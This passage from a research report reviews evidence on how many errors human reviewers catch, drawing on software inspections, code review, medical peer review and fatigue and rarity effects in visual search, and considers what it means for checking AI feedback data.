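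Some software engineers proposed N-fold inspection, in which several teams inspect the same document without seeing each other's findings, and a moderator merges their lists and removes duplicates. Schneider, Martin and Tsai tested the method in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* by giving nine teams a description of what a program should do, with a known number of planted faults. Such a document is closer to expert feedback than code is, because nobody can run it to see whether it is right. The work grows in proportion to the number of teams, and an extra team helps only if it finds faults the others missed. If teams differ from one another no more than individual readers do, most of the benefit will come from the first two or three.

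Whether the gain from more reviewers justifies the cost is a separate question. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, reported that everyone agreed inspections were effective but that their economics were uncertain. By then, they and Toman were already running an experiment at Lucent Technologies on a live project to write a compiler for a telephone switching system. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) published the results in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*.

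For each piece of new code, the researchers randomly chose whether one, two or four reviewers would inspect it, and whether the inspection would take one session or two with different reviewers. When there were two sessions, the researchers also varied whether the programmer fixed the known defects between them. They picked the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months.

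Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting the same number of people into two sessions made no difference. Two separate reviewers did as well as a team of two, and two teams of two did as well as a team of four. This suggests that in a feedback pipeline, the number of people who read an item matters more than the number of formal layers they are divided into.

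The reason four reviewers did no better than two is less clear. Porter and colleagues found that people on larger teams reviewed as well individually as those on smaller teams and seldom found the same defects as their teammates, so four reviewers should have brought nearly twice as many defects to the meeting as two. Porter and colleagues suspect that larger teams may have dismissed some real defects during discussion, since four-person meetings dropped a larger share of the issues that reviewers raised.

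Chance could also have hidden a gain. The comparison used 26 inspections by pairs and 13 by teams of four, and most inspections found only three or four defects, since they typically found about 12 per thousand lines and the average piece of code had about 300 lines. The researchers' simulations suggested that even a few inspections per arrangement would reveal a modest difference, but this depended heavily on how much the number of defects varied between pieces of code.

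Nobody knew the true number of defects either, so the researchers could compare how much the teams found but could not calculate detection rates. They tried to estimate the number with capture-recapture but abandoned the method, partly because reviewers often had no findings in common. The experiment is good evidence that a second reviewer helps, but much weaker evidence that a third and fourth add nothing.

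The sessions with repairs in between are the closest to a pipeline in which each reviewer receives the corrected work of the previous layer. Reviewers in these sessions found no more defects than reviewers in sessions without repairs did over the same period. When each session had one reviewer, the second reviewer generally found fewer defects than the first, as one would expect if the first had already found the easy ones. When each session had two reviewers, the second pair did not find fewer than the first. The researchers ran only nine of these inspections before discontinuing them. With two reviewers per session, the repairs doubled the usual time to complete an inspection, from about 10 working days to 20.

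### What meetings add

Many feedback projects have reviewers discuss an item until they agree. Inspection teams also traditionally meet to compare notes after reading alone, and many engineers believed that the discussion found most of the defects. Researchers test this belief by counting meeting gains, the defects that nobody had written down before the meeting.

The gains from meetings vary widely. Porter and colleagues found gains of 30 percent in their own 130 meetings at Lucent. They report that Votta found about 5 percent in 50 inspections of software designs and that Humphrey gave an average of about 25 percent. They suggest that Votta's reviewers may have prepared more thoroughly because design mistakes are expensive, and that larger design teams leave less for the meeting to find. High gains at Lucent were also strongly associated with particular developers, and developers differed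 in how they used the two phases. Some searched alone and used the meeting only to collect the results.

A gain of 30 percent doesn't prove that the meeting was worthwhile, because the same people might have found those defects by reading alone for another hour. Meetings also have losses, which are defects that somebody found while reading but that never reached the meeting's list. In an earlier experiment with graduate students, also by Porter's group, gains were about as small as Votta's, and losses offset them.

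At Lucent, about half of the issues that reviewers noted while reading alone were false alarms, and only 13 percent were defects that would affect how the program worked. The rest concerned style and ease of maintenance. In the lists that came out of the meetings, false alarms had fallen to 22 percent and defects that affected the program's operation had risen to 18 percent. This is a substantial improvement, because false alarms can do a lot of harm when most of the incoming work is correct.

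This filtering may discard real defects. On average, meetings dropped 26 percent of the issues each reviewer had brought. Porter and colleagues assumed that few of these issues were real defects but could not check, and they suggested that the larger teams did poorly because some were. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the objections that a discussion rejects and sending a sample of them to someone who did not take part.

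### Checklists and assigned perspectives

Developers usually give their reviewers written guidelines, often including a checklist. Studies comparing checklists with unguided reading haven't clearly shown that checklists are better. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) asked 20 final-year students in Nigeria to look for 18 planted errors in 156 lines of code, giving half of them a checklist and the rest no guidance.

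| | Unguided | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, average | 46% | 33% |
| Errors found, range | 28–61% | 22–44% |
| Time spent, average | 59 minutes | 42 minutes |
| False alarms, whole group | 30 | 29 |

Akinola and Osofisan combined the students into notional teams of different sizes and reported no significant difference between the methods. However, a t-test on the individual scores they published shows that a gap as large as the one between 46 and 33 percent would arise only about once in 200 experiments if the checklist had no effect. The checklist seems to have made these students worse at finding errors. The students who used it also finished sooner, so perhaps they stopped when they had answered its questions. This was the students' first inspection and the experiment used one short program, so the result may not hold for checklists in general.

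There are good reasons a checklist might not help, though. Akinola and Osofisan note that the questions are often too general, and that reviewers seldom learn whether to go through the document once per question or read it first and answer afterwards. People also base checklists on mistakes they have seen before, which may lead reviewers to overlook new kinds. This last problem is serious for AI feedback data, because a new model may make mistakes that the people who wrote the guidelines never encountered.

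More specific direction can help. In an experiment on code review, many developers who had missed a security flaw found it once the experimenters warned them about it, but another 60 participants still could not. The first group had missed the flaw because their attention was elsewhere. The second group probably lacked the knowledge to recognise it, so closer reading would not have helped them.

Assigning each reviewer a different perspective directs their attention without requiring anyone to know which error is present. Because each reviewer looks for something different, the team covers more but with less overlap. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* describes an experiment with 48 graduate students in 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements documents using some combination of unguided reading, a checklist, and "scenarios" that gave each reviewer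 a procedure for finding one class of fault. The experimenters expected the scenarios to work best, and concluded that the choice of method significantly affects how well inspections work.

Basili, Green and colleagues developed a related approach called perspective-based reading, in which one reviewer reads as the program's future user, another as its developer and another as its tester. The best evidence for it comes from three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, where teams using assigned perspectives found more distinct defects than teams using checklists, with less effort per defect. But in a separate experiment with 30 participants, the three perspectives did not differ significantly in which defects they covered, which suggests that combining them may cover no more defects than using one.

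These two results are compatible because a perspective gives a reviewer a specific task, such as writing a test for each requirement, which may improve the reading even if reviewers find much the same defects from every perspective. But a new role does not give a reviewer new knowledge, so asking a cardiologist to "read as a statistician" is unlikely to reduce correlated misses as much as hiring a statistician would.

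Some teams also avoid assigned roles because they worry that if the one person responsible for a type of error misses it, no one else is checking for it. As a compromise, a feedback project could have every reviewer judge the whole answer and also give each a specific task, such as recalculating the figures or checking the citations.

### Experts reviewing expert work

Reviewing for a medical journal resembles feedback work more closely than inspecting a short program does, because the reviewers are specialists, the manuscripts are long and mostly competent, and a mistake may lie in the reasoning or in an omission. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to the reviewers one at a time.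 According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper.

On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent. Even if reviewers missed errors independently, two together would find only 49 percent of the major errors in the first paper, and three would find 64 percent.

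The real figures would be lower because some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported this flaw, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

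After the first paper, some reviewers received face-to-face training, some received a self-teaching package and the rest received neither. Schroter and colleagues found that the training made only a slight difference. Both courses were short, so the result is weak evidence about longer training, but a developer's brief introduction to the guidelines is unlikely to turn a reviewer who finds a third of the errors into one who finds most of them.

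The trial may understate how many errors the reviewers noticed. Journal reviews help decide whether to publish a paper, so a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. Yet the reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, so early stopping does not fully explain the low average. In feedback data, unreported errors matter less if the developer discards any item with a serious error, since the reviewer needs to find only one. They matter more if the developer plans to repair the item and use it as a reference answer, because every error the reviewer leaves out remains in the data.

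### Applying the results to feedback data

The detection rates do not transfer well to other material. The same professionals found 75 percent of the faults in one program and 28 percent in another, so a developer has little basis for estimating the rate for, say, legal memos. Comparisons between review arrangements are safer to apply because the participants worked on the same or similar material. Having more than one reviewer helped both on a spreadsheet, where groups of three beat individuals, and on a live software project, where pairs beat individuals.

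Basili and Selby's first group of students found about as large a share of the faults as the professionals, though the two groups did not test all the same programs. This suggests that experiments on students, which researchers often dismiss, are more informative about ordinary code than one might expect. They are probably less informative about hard feedback tasks. A student can often see that a loop runs once too often, but may be unable to tell that a proof applies a theorem whose conditions aren't met, even after reading it carefully.

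The participants also knew they were looking for errors, and the errors were frequent. Akinola and Osofisan planted about one for every nine lines of code. A reviewer in a feedback project may read many correct answers between mistakes and have only minutes for each answer. These conditions would probably lower detection, so routine reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in the experiments.

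Above all, the experimenters counted only errors that nobody would dispute. At Lucent, 60 percent of the issues listed at the meetings concerned readability or coding style. Most of these arose because reviewers preferred different conventions, and some reviewers always reported them while others never did. Porter and colleagues could exclude them because they had a clear definition of a defect as something that would stop the program from working properly. A project that collects preferences or grades for open-ended answers has no such definition for much of its data. Its reviewers may raise many similar objections, and these experiments don't show how many of those are errors.

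## Records of code inspection and review in companies

Companies that inspected code at scale mostly reported finding between 55 and 90 percent of the defects, which is more than most single reviewers found in experiments. Part of the difference comes from how defects were counted. An experimenter who plants errors knows how many there are, but a company can count only those that somebody eventually finds.

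### Fagan's inspections at IBM

Michael Fagan came to software from hardware engineering, where a mistake that reached the silicon meant scrapping the parts. At IBM in the 1970s, he and his team spent three and a half years developing a procedure for catching programming errors early. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes two main inspections, one of the detailed design before coding and one of the code before testing.

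A team usually has four members. The moderator runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project. The others are the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. They work through five steps:

1. **Overview.** The group learns what the program is supposed to do. Fagan considered this step unnecessary for code inspections.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the material alone, along with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
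3. **Inspection.** One member, usually the programmer, talks the group through every piece of logic while everyone looks for errors. The moderator records each error and its severity, and the group does not stop to work out a solution.
4. **Rework.** The designer or programmer fixes the errors.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator makes sure that every error has been dealt with. If the fixes changed more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

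Sessions last no more than two hours, and Fagan insisted that managers never use the results to judge a programmer's performance. The follow-up step would also be useful in feedback projects, because an expert who rewrites a rubric can introduce a new mistake.

Fagan's best-documented case is a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. The design and code inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. The programmers found another 8 per thousand while testing the parts and preparing for the acceptance test. Nobody found any more in the acceptance test or in six months of use, so Fagan credited the inspections with finding 82 percent of the errors. In another case, inspections of a systems programming project found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

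Both figures cover two layers of review. If the two inspections were equally good and missed errors independently, each would have found about 58 percent of the errors at Aetna and 42 percent in the systems project. These estimates are rough, because a design inspection can't find coding mistakes made after it.

Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, in which the author leads a less structured discussion of the work. Later testing found 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines in an inspected sample than in a sample that had gone through a walk-through. This comparison does not require knowing the total number of errors, but one sample may have contained more errors to begin with.

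He also used detection rates to predict how many errors remained. If inspections usually find half of the errors and one has just found 10, about 10 probably remain. A program in which the team found many errors may therefore need another inspection or harder testing. The same reasoning applies to a batch of feedback data that needed many corrections, provided the reviewers were about as thorough as usual. If they were unusually thorough, many corrections may mean that fewer errors are left.

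### The spread of reported rates

*Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) collected the rates that companies had published over the following two decades. The table lists some of them.

| Organisation or project | Share of defects found by inspection | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, United Kingdom | 93% | Defects over the life of a product |
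| Cardiac Pacemakers | 70–90% | Faults detected during development |
| Bull | About 70% | Code inspections, as of the end of system testing |
| One Hewlett-Packard division | 60–70% | Typical results, mainly for code |
| Real-time system of 700,000 lines | 64% and 54% | Code and design inspections, respectively |
| ICL | 57.7% | Software inspections |
| Hewlett-Packard sales and inventory system | 19% | Defects that testing could also find |

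The two Hewlett-Packard results differ by a factor of more than three. The range is even wider in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006), which combined published results on reviews of all kinds of software documents. Rates ranged from 8.5 to 92.7 percent, with a mean of 34 percent and a median of 30 percent. The mean for testing was about 50 percent.

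Wagner's mean is not an estimate of what a typical company achieves. He gave every result the same weight, whether it came from a single experiment or was already an average, because he often didn't know the sample sizes. His mean also combines experiments with company records, which may explain why it is so far below most figures in the table.

Writers also often say that inspections find 57 percent of defects on average. Akinola and Osofisan, for example, cite Briand and colleagues for this figure. Briand and colleagues used it as the most likely detection rate in a simulation of how much money inspections save, and did not measure it across the industry. Their lowest and highest rates were 19 and 70 percent for code inspections, and 25 and 84 percent for design inspections, with 57 percent as the most likely rate for both. The 57 percent for code is an average of several published figures,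 and the 57 percent for design is the midpoint between one project's result and a published industry mean. The figure is a reasonable summary of what successful companies reported by 1997, but a poor prediction for any particular review.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The largest problem is that a company doesn't know how many defects were present, so it normally calculates the share an inspection caught by dividing by the number found so far. If an inspection finds 60 defects, testers then find 10, and users report another 30 over the next two years, the calculated share falls from 86% after testing to 60% two years later.

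| When the company calculates the rate | Defects known | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| After testing | 70 | 86% |
| After two years of use | 100 | 60% |
| If it also knew of 20 defects that nobody ever reports | 120 | 50% |

The inspection is the same in every row. A company with careless testers or few users will report a better rate than one that searches hard for the errors its inspectors missed. If the testers at Aetna found only half of the errors that reached them, about the average in Wagner's survey, another 8 errors per thousand statements remained, and the inspections found 70 percent rather than 82 percent. Six months without a reported error makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since some parts of a program may rarely run.

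The problem is worse for feedback data, because a later auditor may be the developer's only way to learn what the reviewer missed. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, the reviewer finds 120 of the 200 errors and an equally able auditor finds another 30. The reviewer's detection rate appears to be 120 out of 150, or 80 percent, but is actually 60 percent. Without an audit, it would appear to be 100 percent.

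The denominator can also be too large. Programmers introduce new defects while fixing old ones, and inspectors could not have caught defects that did not exist yet. Briand and colleagues describe a stricter method in which a company traces each later defect to its origin and counts only those that the inspection should have caught. This makes the rate fairer, but someone has to judge what a reviewer should have noticed.

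Companies also disagree about what a defect is. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, distinguish three definitions in the literature. The narrowest counts only code that makes the program fail or give unsatisfactory results. A wider one counts any incorrect code, even if it never causes a failure. The widest counts every departure from good quality, including a confusing variable name. Suppose reviewers find 20 defects that affect how a program works and 70 that only make it harder to read, and testers later find another 20 of the first kind. Under the narrow definition, reviewers found 20 of 40 defects, or 50 percent. Under the widest, they found 90 of 110, or 82 percent, because the readability defects also count and testers don't find those.

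Finally, companies with poor results have little reason to publish them. Briand and colleagues acknowledge that weak programmes are probably under-represented in their data, and that such companies may never have collected the numbers. Fagan (2002), in *A History of Software Inspections*, blames weak results on organisations that adopted only part of his method or carried it out badly. He may be right, since a checking procedure can easily become a formality. But he was selling training in the method, and if every poor result counts as a badly run inspection, no result could show that well-run inspections sometimes fail.

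Companies could benefit from inspections without very high detection rates. Briand and colleagues describe a team at Bull that was spending six hours of testing on each failure in some rewritten code. The team switched from testing to inspecting the code and found defects in less than an hour each. In the simulation, adding code inspections to a project that otherwise relied on testing cut the cost of finding and fixing defects by an average of 39 percent.

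This argument for review is weaker for feedback data, where a missed error seldom leads to a long search later. The value of correcting a wrong preference depends on how much that preference would have harmed the model, and this harm is much harder to measure than hours of testing.

### What reviewers comment on

Most companies have replaced formal inspections with modern code review, an informal, tool-based check of each change to a program. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, describe the usual process. A programmer submits a change with a short description, and the tool notifies one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the change when it suits them, comment on it, and discuss the comments with the programmer and each other. They then accept the change, reject it or ask for more work. Many feedback pipelines resemble this process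 more than they resemble Fagan's meetings. In code review, later reviewers can often read the others' comments before forming an opinion.

Programmers mainly review code to find defects, but most of their comments are about something else. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli interviewed and surveyed Microsoft staff and classified hundreds of review comments. They concluded that reviews were less about defects than people expected. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), also drawing on Microsoft's experience, reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that about 15 percent of comments pointed to a possible defect, and fewer still to one serious enough to block the change. At least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain.

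Mäntylä and Lassenius found a similar pattern when they sat in on nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software. Over 70 percent of the issues concerned how easy the code was to understand or change, about 20 percent affected how the program worked, and the rest were false alarms. In 23 student reviews, 13 percent of the issues affected how the program worked. At Lucent, where Porter and colleagues ran their experiment, the figure was 18 percent. The Lucent and Microsoft results agree even though the Lucent inspections were formal and the Microsoft reviews were not.

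Testing before the review probably lowered the share of functional defects. At the engineering software company, programmers made sure a new feature basically worked before asking for a review, so reviewers never saw the most obvious failures. Similarly, when experts reread their answers before submitting them, fewer obvious errors reach a reviewer.

The title of Czerwonka and colleagues' paper is stronger than their numbers support, because the share of comments that concern defects does not show what share of the defects reviewers found. If 15 of 100 comments identify real defects, the reviewers found 75 percent of the defects in code that contained 20, but only 10 percent in code that contained 150. Comments about readability don't affect either percentage, except by taking time that reviewers could have spent looking for defects.

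Comments on readability can also be useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing, one of them badly structured. Programmers took 28 percent longer to add a feature to the badly structured program and 36 percent longer to fix errors in it. The closest equivalent to bad structure in feedback data is a vague rubric criterion, which an AI grader may apply to thousands of answers. Rewording the explanation attached to a single preference is much less useful, particularly if the developer trains only on the choice.

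A feedback project should record corrected errors separately from changes in wording, because a vendor's count of the items its reviewers changed may reflect mostly style edits. Review logs are also an incomplete record of what review accomplished. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports that programmers discarded between 7 and 35 percent of review comments, and that 10 to 22 percent of the changes made during review did not follow from any written comment.

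### Review coverage and later defects

Researchers also judge review by checking whether the more thoroughly reviewed parts of a program have fewer problems later. They use review coverage, the share of changes to a component that somebody reviewed. Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, report that earlier studies found fewer fixes after release in components with high coverage. They considered the link between review and the introduction of bugs still largely unexplored, and studied it in three large open-source systems.

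With this approach, nobody has to estimate how many defects the reviewers missed. However, a link between review coverage and later fixes doesn't prove that review removed the defects. Programmers may skip review when they are in a hurry, and hurried work contains more mistakes whether or not anyone reviews it, which would make review look more useful than it is. Review could also look less useful than it is if teams take most care to review the complicated components, which tend to have more defects anyway.

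Coverage also rises as much when a reviewer approves a change after a glance as when the reviewer spends an hour on it. A vendor's assurance that a second expert checked every item likewise describes only coverage, and that expert could have caught almost any share of the errors.

A feedback project could avoid the problem of hurried work by choosing at random which items get a second review. Independent experts could then examine a sample from both groups without knowing which items got one. If the second review works, the items that received it should contain fewer errors. The experts would miss some errors in both groups, and the comparison might somewhat exaggerate the benefit because errors that remain after a second review tend to be harder to see. It would still be more informative than a count of reviewed items.

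### Comparing the records with the experiments

The high rates in company records are mostly consistent with the experiments. Most of the experimental rates are for one person, while Fagan's are for a team of about four and often cover two inspections. In the earlier projections from experiments, four people would find 50 to 86 percent of the errors, depending on the material. Most of the company figures fall within that range, though some are probably inflated because their denominators omit some defects. The IBM result of 93 percent is above the range.

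Fagan and later researchers disagree more clearly about meetings. Fagan reported that people found some flagrant errors while preparing alone but far more in the meeting. At Lucent, reviewers had noted most of the defects before the meeting. Fagan's instructions may explain much of the difference, since he told people to use preparation to understand the program and the meeting to find errors.

The effect of experience also seems to depend on the kind of experience. In Basili and Selby's experiment, years of experience had only a weak relationship with the number of faults found. At Microsoft, familiarity with the code mattered a great deal. Czerwonka and colleagues report that code authors considered only 33 percent of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program. By the reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was about 67 percent, and by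 the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average.

These results are compatible because someone can have programmed for 20 years without ever seeing the code in question. They suggest that a feedback project should keep reviewers on one type of task for a while and be wary of relying on their first few batches. The evidence for this is indirect, though. Authors may call a comment useful because it is easy to act on, and reviewers who gave poor comments may not have been asked back. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* also found that who did the reviewing had no effect on how many changes followed, although some reviewers could still have found more of the serious errors.

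## Evidence on reviewer fatigue

Keeping reviewers on one type of task may improve their judgement, but it also makes the work repetitive, and tired reviewers might miss more errors. "Fatigue" can mean several problems. Reviewers may get worse the longer they work, skim the end of a long item, read too fast, or become reluctant to report errors because errors are rare. The evidence is strongest for rarity. In many kinds of visual search, people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. There is also good experimental evidence that programmers find fewer defects in the last file they review than in the first. Specialists reading breast X-rays showed no clear decline over long sessions, and the evidence on speed is too weak to say how much reading too fast reduces accuracy.

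Most of the studies below come from medical screening, airport security and laboratory search tasks, and none followed paid annotators. They are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect in feedback data than to its size.

### Time on task

The idea that attention fades goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock for two hours and report whenever its hand jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and many laboratory studies have since found similar declines.

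In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) in batches of about 40 women. If both readers work in the same order and tire towards the end of a batch, they will tend to miss the same cancers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reversing the order for one reader would help. The trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. For each batch, a computer randomly chose whether the two readers would work in the same order or in opposite orders.

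Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of the women in the opposite-order group and 0.87 percent in the same-order group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is -0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the gain of one extra cancer per 2,000 women that the researchers had hoped for. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that prevented this.

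The trial shows that reordering does little for batches of this length, but it is weaker evidence that readers don't tire. Suppose each reader misses 20 percent of the cancers in the first half of a batch and 40 percent in the second. If two readers work in the same order, they both miss the same 4 percent of the cancers in the first half and 16 percent in the second, or 10 percent on average. If they work in opposite orders, they both miss the same 8 percent in each half. If someone settles every disagreement correctly, using opposite orders raises the share of cancers found from 90 to 92 percent, a relative gain of about 2 percent. The trial's confidence interval includes gains of up to about 5 percent, so even a doubling of the miss rate could have gone undetected.

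A second analysis of the same data gives more direct evidence. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared how often the first reader found a cancer at different positions in the batch. The odds of finding one were between 7 percent lower and 5 percent higher at the 40th case than at the first. However, a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and many readers work through several in a row.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed readers for up to 200 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. They counted probable misses using records of cancers diagnosed within three years of a clear result. They found no significant decline in detection, but their estimate is less precise for long sessions. The estimated change in the odds of finding a cancer ranges from a 0.6 percent fall to a 0.08 percent rise for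 every five cases. Over 200 cases, that adds up to anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3 percent.

False alarms fell much more clearly. Readers wanted further tests for 4.7 percent of women at the start of a session and 3.2 percent by the 200th case. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per case to 55. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19 percent over the first 100 cases, and detected cancers fell by 5 percent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter about what counted as suspicious, and that detection fell less in England because of where English readers had set their threshold.

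Unlike Mackworth's observers, readers in these studies chose their own pace and breaks, and the image stayed on the screen. Many feedback reviewers have the same advantages, but they may tire differently. Reading a mammogram takes a median of 36 seconds, while checking a proof may mean holding an argument in mind for an hour.

### Position within an item

Code review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most programmers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined whether files further down get less attention. They collected 219,476 proposed changes, 26,685 of which had received review comments, from 138 open-source Java projects. Later files received fewer comments, even after they allowed for the size of each change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The correlation was weak, at about −0.2,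 and a file without comments may have no defects.

They therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, mostly professional developers, reviewed a change spread over five files. The first and last files each contained a planted defect. One defect failed to give a discount to customers at a certain membership level, and the other, a missing "break" statement, made the program charge the wrong shipping cost. The researchers swapped the two files for about half of the participants and did not tell anyone about the defects.

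| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The effect of position was statistically significant for the missing discount but not for the missing "break". The difference between these results could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that position matters for only one of the defects. Of the participants who found only one of the two defects, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. A split that uneven would occur less than 2 percent of the time if position made no difference.

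Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them said that a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects. Reviewers may therefore be sincere but wrong when they tell a developer that they read all of a long answer carefully.

The change had only about 250 lines, so the effect does not seem to require hours of work. Reviewers could similarly neglect the last steps of a proof or the last criteria in a long rubric. The effect may differ in size there, since a proof's later steps depend on its earlier ones and reviewers often give the final answer special attention.

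### Speed

Records of reading speed are hard to interpret because reviewers read easy material faster, and easy material usually contains fewer errors. Panko and Ordway cite two studies in which difficult programs had at least twice the fault rate of simple ones. For example, if simple code had 10 defects per thousand lines and difficult code had 20, inspectors who found 60 percent of the defects in each would report 6 per thousand lines in the simple code and 12 in the difficult code. If they also read the simple code faster, fast reading would appear to halve the number of defects found, although speed had no effect on the percentage found.

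Comparing people who read the same material avoids this problem. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the time participants spent on the review was not clearly related to whether they found either defect. But the researchers had excluded anyone who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes, so the most careless reviewers were missing. Some reviewers may also have taken longer because they found the code confusing.

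Mammogram readers sped up by a quarter without a clear loss of detection, but the faster pace was their choice. In the Norwegian study, researchers attributed 17 percent of the small fall in detected cancers to faster reading. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners is more worrying because a decline developed over time when images came at a high rate, though there was little sign of one at a low or medium rate.

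Reviewers can speed up because the material is familiar or because they have to meet a quota. The reassuring results on time on task come from people who could slow down for a difficult case. Those results may not apply to reviewers whose vendor allows a fixed number of minutes per item or pays a flat fee for each one, since both arrangements discourage slowing down.

### When errors are rare

A second reviewer usually receives cleaner work than the first, which may make errors easier to miss. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known early experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

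*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) looked for the effect among breast radiologists at an American hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, unmarked, and one of 14 radiologists read each case. About 1 percent of the mammograms the radiologists saw in this period showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

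The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but interruptions or time pressure could also have affected the results. Misses rose from 12 percent in the laboratory to 30 percent in the clinic. If the radiologists had only been more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic, false alarms should have fallen from 27 percent to about 10 percent. They fell only to 20 percent, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue there. With just 50 healthy cases, though, the smaller fall could be due to chance.

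*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The average effect is probably an overestimate, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data, but it is too large and consistent for these biases to account for all of it.

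Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people had often noticed the target but had already pressed the "absent" button out of habit, and that they caught many of these mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. Such slips are unlikely to explain much in feedback projects, where a reviewer spends minutes on an item and can usually go back. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on an experiment with 60 people. Mind wandering could explain why a reviewer misses an error after approving 30 good answers in a row.

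How often each type of error occurs may matter, as well as the overall error rate. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed a very large number of searches in a game where players look for forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players also had less practice with the rare items, which may explain some of the difference. Reviewers of medical answers could likewise be good at spotting common errors, such as wrong doses, but poor at spotting rare ones, such as a misused statistical test.

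### What rarity means for a second tier

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 200 errors, the first reviewer leaves 80 errors, so 8 percent of the items the second reviewer sees contain an error. Many laboratory experiments on rare targets use rates of 2 to 10 percent. The earlier calculations assumed that the second reviewer would still find 60 percent of ordinary errors and wrongly object to 5 percent of correct answers. Suppose instead that rarity makes the reviewer more reluctant to object, so that detection falls to 50 percent. If the reviewer's underlying ability stays the same, then under the standard model of such decisions, the rate of wrong objections falls to about 3 percent. The table does not account for the remaining errors also being harder to see.

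| | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 80 | 48 | 40 |
| False alarms, out of 920 correct items | 46 | 27 |
| Errors left if the reviewer's verdict stands | 78 | 67 |
| Errors left if an adjudicator rules correctly on every objection | 32 | 40 |

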